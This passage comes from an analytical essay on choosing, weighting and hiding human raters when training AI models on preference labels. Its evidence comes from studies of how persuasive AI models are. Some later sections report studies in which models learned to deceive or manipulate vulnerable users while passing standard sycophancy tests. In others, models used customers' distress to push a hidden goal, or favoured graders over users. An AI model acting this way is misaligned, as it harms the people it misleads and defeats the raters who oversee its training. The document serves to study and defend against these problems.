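*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the Dawid-Skene steps to preference labels without gold items. It used the results to choose the winning answer in each pair and to decide how strongly the pair should influence training. In one of its datasets, MultiPref, the estimated reliability of the 227 raters averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs, so excluding the lowest-scoring raters would mainly remove people about whom little was known.

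Their method improved the trained models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures how often a model's answers beat those of an older version of GPT-4. The win rate rose in 10 of 12 comparisons, including a typical one where it went from 43.7% to 46.6%. Simply removing the pairs that raters felt least confident about gave 45.2% in the same setting, so the reliability estimates added 1.4 points. However, Arena-Hard uses automatic judging, and a win rate doesn't show whether the labels became more accurate.

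Two features of the method could make the problem of persuasion worse. It gives a unanimous pair about 1.8 times the influence of an evenly split one, so pairs in which a wrong answer fools every rater get the most influence. It also drops pairs that it classifies as ties, which made up 29% of MultiPref, compared with 12% under a simple vote. Like Nvidia's agreement filter, this step may remove the judgements of the few raters who noticed a flaw.

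Correcting for how raters use a rating scale doesn't help with this problem either. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) studied 1,394 people who scored AI answers from 0 to 100. Some people give high scores to everything, and some use only the middle of the scale. Raj adjusted a reward model's predictions for each person's use of the scale, which reduced the typical error by 8.58%, but the model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer in a pair stayed at 68.34%. Stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change the order of the answers, so it can't move a persuasive wrong answer below a better one.

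### Separating consistency from susceptibility

Most of this research describes a rater by one number, which measures how reliable or consistent the person is. Persuasion calls for another. The following model is an illustration, not a published result:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β × [Δquality + γ × Δpersuasiveness])

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), the curve from the Bradley-Terry formula. Δquality is how much better answer a is than answer b, and Δpersuasiveness is how much more persuasive it is. β is the rater's consistency, and raters with a high β nearly always choose the answer that seems better to them. γ is the rater's susceptibility, or how much persuasiveness sways them compared with quality. A rater with γ = 0 responds only to quality.

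An ordinary reward model has one score per answer, so it has to average over raters. When the differences between answers are small, σ(x) is close to ½ + x/4, and the averaging is simple. If the developer gives each rater's labels a weight w, the gap between the learned scores is proportional to

Δquality + γ̄ × Δpersuasiveness, where γ̄ = Σ(w × β × γ) / Σ(w × β)

The learned reward therefore includes an average of the raters' susceptibility, however many labels the developer collects. Because β appears in the average, consistent raters count for more than careless ones. A consistent but gullible rater distorts the reward more than a gullible rater who often clicks at random, so filtering for consistency could raise the average, γ̄.

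Shapira and colleagues derive a closely related result for sycophancy. In their analysis, whether the learned reward favours agreeing with a mistaken user depends on raters' average lean towards agreement, measured in log-odds.

Suppose all raters are equally consistent, but three quarters have a γ of 1 and the rest have a γ of 0.2. The right answer is 1 unit higher in quality, but the wrong one is 1.5 units higher in persuasiveness.

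| Treatment of the less susceptible raters | Average susceptibility (γ̄) | Right answer's lead in learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight as everyone else | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Triple weight | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Only these raters | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Weighting puts the right answer narrowly ahead here. Exclusion gives it a much clearer lead, but some susceptibility remains. If no rater has a negative γ, weighting can bring γ̄ to zero only if some raters have a γ of zero and the developer gives all the others zero weight.

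The alternative is to measure γ and correct for it. Suppose one group of raters has a γ of 0.5, another has a γ of 1, and the developer trains a separate reward model on each. Doubling the first group's scores and subtracting the second group's gives

2 × (quality + 0.5 × persuasiveness) − (quality + persuasiveness) = quality

The susceptible raters are useful in this case because they show how much of the score came from persuasion. But the correction magnifies random error. If the two groups' scores are equally noisy, the corrected score has five times the variance of either one. Errors in the estimates of γ would leave some of the effect of persuasion in the corrected score.

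Ordinary preference labels can't supply those estimates. If a rater prefers a polished answer and nobody knows whether it is right, the choice could reflect either the answer's quality or its persuasiveness. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that when raters differ in hidden ways, comparisons between two answers can't identify the mix of preferences among them, and researchers need rankings of three or more answers. Measuring γ would still require gold items, because rankings don't show which preferences track the truth.

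### Choosing whom to ask

A developer could also choose the right rater for each pair instead of weighting labels after collecting them. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) models each rater as consistent in one area and unreliable elsewhere. Daniels-Koch and Freedman trained simulated robots on feedback from four artificial raters. When the most expert rater answered each question, instead of one picked at random, the average score rose from 259 to 890 on a walking task and from 396 to 756 on balancing a pole. However, the algorithm knew each rater's expertise in advance, which they acknowledge isn't possible with real people.

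In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) added the cost of asking a rater. In one simulation, a system recommends academic conferences to a student and can ask three professors which kinds of paper are most relevant. One professor answers at random, one is barely better and one is almost always right. A system that could choose which professor to ask did much better than one that asked a professor at random, which typically failed to find the best conference.

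The best choice was sometimes the less reliable professor, because someone who never makes mistakes gives the same answer whether two papers differ slightly or enormously. A less reliable person makes more mistakes when the papers are close, so the error rate shows how large the difference is. This is an argument against excluding weak raters, but it assumes that mistakes depend only on quality. If persuasion causes the mistakes, the error rate also reflects how persuasive the wrong answer is.

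Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate a rater's consistency, β, by asking the rater repeatedly about one pair, which is in effect a gold item. The estimate is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often the rater picks the better answer. This is also the voting weight of an independent rater. Their model assumes that β can't be negative, so no rater does worse than chance and collecting more ratings eventually identifies the better answer. Raters who are right only 40% of the time on persuasive pairs violate that assumption. Freedman and colleagues also warn that biased estimates could lead a system to consult some demographic groups less often.

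*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) allows for raters who are worse than chance. Its method learns a trust score for each rater along with the reward, and reverses a rater's labels if the score is negative. With three reliable simulated raters and one who always favoured the worse option, it learned the right reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three adversarial ones, it learned the reverse every time. The labels fit equally well if every score and every preference changes sign, so the method follows whichever side has more raters.

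Persuadable raters are also harder to correct than adversarial ones because they are wrong only some of the time. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated a rater who reversed preferences at random on a quarter or half of the pairs, the method gave the rater less weight but could not recover the reversed labels. A single trust score can't describe a rater who is reliable on most pairs and misled on a few.

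It might be better to vary the treatment by pair, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman did for expertise. In the panel of 16, weighted votes did better on most pairs, but the strong rater alone did better on persuasive ones. A developer could use gold items to find the subjects on which ordinary raters score below 50%. Pairs on those subjects would go only to raters who pass a test on them, and everyone would vote on the rest.

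## Would a selected panel keep its advantage as models grow more persuasive?

A panel chosen for resistance would probably stay a little harder to fool than an unselected one, but the benefit would be canceled if AI models became modestly more persuasive. Hiring tests and voting weights are based on how raters respond to the models available at the time. Training then changes the model, partly by teaching it what persuades the panel.

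### AI models now out-argue champion debaters

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI models and people (g = 0.02, where 0.2 counts as a small effect). But its search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. In seven of the 12 comparisons, participants read a single message instead of having a conversation.

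*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on political persuasion with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it wrote. After further training, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 3.5 points more on a 100-point scale than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training would add only 1.6 points to the opinion shift. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute likewise expects that future gains may come more from later training than from larger models.

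*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison between AI and skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The experts were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

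| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with their sense that their partner had made things up (r = 0.05).

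Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to help a developer, because raters record their labels within minutes of reading an answer.

### Pressure minus resistance

A simple model puts the benefit of screening and the growth in persuasiveness on the same scale. Suppose that

log-odds of accepting a wrong answer = persuasive pressure of the answer − resistance of the rater

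By the earlier estimate, hiring the fifth of applicants with the best questionnaire scores would lower acceptance from 71% to about 65.5%. In log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds, where 50% acceptance is 0), that is a drop from 0.90 to 0.64, so the screen adds about 0.25 to the panel's resistance.

Jones and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5 with human advisers suggests how much pressure can vary. When arguing for wrong answers in the final conversations, human advisers succeeded 33% of the time and GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time. The difference is 1.24 in log-odds, about five times what the screen adds. The table shows what a rise in pressure would do to both kinds of panel.

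| Rise in pressure | Wrong answers accepted, unselected raters | Wrong answers accepted, selected raters | Benefit of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 65.5% | 5.5 points |
| 0.25 | 76% | 71% | 5 points |
| 1.24 | 89% | 87% | 3 points |
| 2.5 | 97% | 96% | 1 point |

Once pressure has risen by 0.25, the selected panel makes as many mistakes as the unselected one did at the start. Screening therefore buys a delay:

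delay = 0.25 / yearly rise in pressure

If pressure rose by 0.5 a year, the delay would be six months. Nobody has measured the yearly rise for raters, but the update to GPT-4o allows a very rough estimate. If opinions on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, a gain of 3.5 points is 0.14 standard deviations. Multiplying by 1.81, the usual conversion to log-odds, gives 0.25. On that estimate, less than eight months of changes to one model were enough to cancel the screen's whole benefit.

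A stricter screen would not help much. Each standard deviation on the questionnaire adds about 0.18, so hiring only the top 1% of applicants, who average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, would add 0.48. To offset a rise of 1.24, the panel would have to average nearly seven standard deviations above the mean. The test with twenty persuasive wrong arguments looked better. On the assumptions used earlier, it cut acceptance from 71% to 53%, but that adds only 0.78, still less than 1.24.

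The 1.24 figure is uncertain because it comes from only about 130 conversations, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 2. Human advisers also conceded in 6.4% of their conversations, while GPT-5 never did, and some people never argued for their assigned answer. If all these lapses happened while the adviser was defending a wrong answer, the gap among those who kept arguing would be closer to 0.5. But persistence is part of what makes GPT-5 persuasive, so it would be wrong to remove all of its effect from the comparison.

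### When a fixed advantage is the wrong assumption

In the model, a more persuasive AI raises the pressure on everyone equally. This assumption seems roughly true for most traits. In the comparison with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI had a significant lead over human persuaders in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants. Of the 14 characteristics they tested, only participants' initial opinion and their knowledge of the issue clearly changed the size of the lead. The AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more.

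More knowledgeable people were therefore less affected by the switch from a human persuader to an AI, so choosing raters for their knowledge might become more useful as models improve. The difference is small, though, and participants discussed policies, which have no agreed right answer.

The assumption also fails when a rater can settle the question. Let v be the share of wrong answers that a rater can expose by checking. Then

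chance of accepting a wrong answer = (1 − v) × chance of accepting one that the rater can't check

If v is 30%, the rater never accepts more than 70% of wrong answers, however persuasive those answers become. Knowledge and good tools can create such a ceiling, whereas a general reluctance to be persuaded only shifts the curve. But v falls, and the ceiling rises, if training teaches the model to make errors that pass the usual checks, as happened with the programs in the study by Wen and colleagues.

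Pressure might also stop rising, since people can be persuaded only so far according to some theories of communication. A developer can also reduce the pressure directly. In the debater study, limiting the AI to human length and speed made it 4.2 points less persuasive, or about 0.3 in log-odds by the same rough conversion. Limiting the length of the answers that raters see might therefore protect labels about as much as screening, without rejecting four in five applicants. But shortening a correct answer leaves less room for evidence that it is correct.

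Finally, the formula covers only wrong answers. GPT-5 was also more persuasive than the human advisers when it was right, but by only 0.65 in log-odds, about half the gap for wrong answers. Participants therefore distinguished right from wrong advice less well with GPT-5 (d′ of 0.44, against 0.83 with human advisers). Unless that difference is due to chance, stronger persuaders also make labels less informative.

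### What a model learns from its panel

So far, persuasive pressure has risen for reasons unrelated to the panel. But training also rewards the model for whatever the panel approves, so a panel that resists some kinds of persuasion will teach the model to use others.

Suppose an answer has room for only one of flattery or a long list of citations. Flattery adds 0.6 to the log-odds that ordinary raters accept the answer, but only 0.1 for selected raters. Citations add 0.5 for both groups. A model trained on ordinary raters' labels will learn to flatter, and its flattery will raise the log-odds by 0.5 less for selected raters than for ordinary ones. If the model is then trained on the selected panel's labels, it will switch to citations, which add 0.5 for the panel. This is only 0.1 less than flattery added for ordinary raters, so the panel has lost most of the advantage measured at hiring.

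Models differ in how they persuade. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%, according to Jones and colleagues. When defending a wrong answer, GPT-5 more often made misleading statements, which are technically true but point to the wrong conclusion (84% against 66%). Raters hired for ignoring GPT-4.5's flattery would have had little use for that strength against GPT-5. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found differences between companies, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. A developer would therefore need to rewrite the gold items with each new model's arguments and test the same raters again.

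Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind, then used it to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies. With open-source models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so the loss of accuracy looks like a by-product of packing in more claims. A panel that prefers answers that seem well supported could push a model in the same direction, even if none of its members like false claims.

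### Should developers remove, hide or rotate raters?

A model that can recognise susceptible people may learn to mislead only them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with small models and simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Even when only 2% of users approved of harmful answers that the others would reject, the models learned to identify those users from cues in the conversation. The models behaved badly with them and normally with everyone else, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the change. Using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

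Newer models can single people out without being trained to do it. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option the model would not otherwise have recommended. Fourteen pushed the option, while the exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used a customer's distress or money trouble to push it. The models did not single out customers who said they knew little about the subject. Because the researchers told the models what to do, the results show what models can do, not what they would learn from raters.

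Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are better protected than users in one respect, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can therefore learn only tactics that work on the panel as a whole. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) explains that, in theory, training on people's preferences optimises an average over their types when those types are hidden. Hiding raters' identities therefore prevents the model from targeting individual raters, but it may treat everyone in a way that suits the average rater, including that rater's weaknesses.

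Removing susceptible raters can't replace hiding raters' identities, because no test finds every susceptible rater. Suppose 20% of applicants are susceptible, and a strict test rejects 90% of them along with half of everyone else. About 5% of the people hired will still be susceptible, more than the 2% that was enough for exploitation in the simulations. The model can learn to exploit those raters if it can recognise them, but otherwise they make up only about 5% of the average.

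Hiding identities is therefore the first step, and it takes little effort. Identities leak mainly when raters chat with the model and then judge its replies, because the way they write reveals something about them. A developer can have one person write the conversation and another judge it, and can remove personal details that the answer doesn't depend on. Removing the most susceptible raters then lowers the average further, but has the drawbacks for representation described earlier.

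A model might still adapt to what it believes about raters in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports an experiment with versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned them on invented documents in which graders wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another. The models often did what the graders wanted. In principle, a model that learned from public documents how a company selects its raters could tailor its answers to that kind of person, even without any clue about who was judging.

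Rotating panels should help against the quirks of a particular group, because a tactic that works on one panel earns less reward when the next panel recognizes it. Rotation won't help if every panel has passed the same test, since the raters will tend to share the same blind spots, so the panels would need to differ in background and in how the developer chose them. Keeping one panel out of training would also be useful. If the training panel's approval of a new model rises much more than the outside panel's, the model has probably adapted to the raters who trained it.

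### Where selection could still help

Selecting raters for resistance helps more when wrong answers are only moderately persuasive. An extra 0.25 of resistance multiplies the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 0.78. If unselected raters accept 10% of wrong answers, selected ones would accept about 8%, a fifth fewer. If unselected raters accept 89%, selected ones would accept about 86%, only 3% fewer. Most answers that raters see come from models that weren't instructed to mislead anyone, so raters often face less persuasive pressure than participants did in the experiments with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

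Selecting raters should also help with questions that a careful person can settle. One question in the experiments by Jones and colleagues asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days was half its final size. The answer is day nine, because it doubled once more after that. When GPT-4.5 defended day five, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Across all wrong answers, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 together conceded 11% of the time when the person had initially disagreed and 2.6% when the person had agreed. A rater who does the sum can expose an error like this whatever the model writes, and people who enjoy thinking are more likely to do the sum. But neither model ever conceded on 11 of the 30 questions, so many wrong answers are much easier to defend.

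### Disagreement as a warning

A developer could also recruit both resistant and susceptible raters and look for answers that the two groups rate differently. This comparison needs no gold items, so it could cover questions whose right answer nobody knows.

How well the warning works depends on how persuasive the model already is. The most and least resistant fifths of applicants on the questionnaire would average 2.8 standard deviations apart, or about 0.5 in log-odds. The pressure-minus-resistance model then predicts these acceptance rates for wrong answers:

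| Average rater | Least resistant fifth | Most resistant fifth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 4% | 2 points |
| 20% | 24% | 16% | 8 points |
| 50% | 56% | 44% | 13 points |
| 71% | 76% | 66% | 10 points |
| 95% | 96% | 94% | 2 points |

As a model becomes more persuasive, disagreement between raters grows, peaks when wrong answers fool about half of them, and then shrinks, because a model that fools almost everyone produces as little disagreement as one that fools almost no one. The developer therefore has to start measuring while models are still weak and treat a later fall in disagreement with suspicion. Detecting a difference of ten points takes roughly 300 independent labels from each group, a small number for a preference dataset.

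*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) goes further by using disagreement during training. It simulates three raters, one reliable, one partly fooled by deceptive outcomes and one erratic, and reduces the reward wherever their scores diverge. The method has the same weakness as the warning, since an answer that deceives all three equally produces no disagreement and therefore no penalty.

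The groups will also disagree about things other than errors. Susceptible raters are more likely to accept persuasive answers that are right, too, so a split may show only that an answer is persuasive. The groups may also have different tastes. A change in the level of disagreement after a round of training is therefore more informative than the level itself, and someone still has to check a sample of the disputed answers. The developer also has to keep some susceptible raters, even if it doesn't train on their labels.
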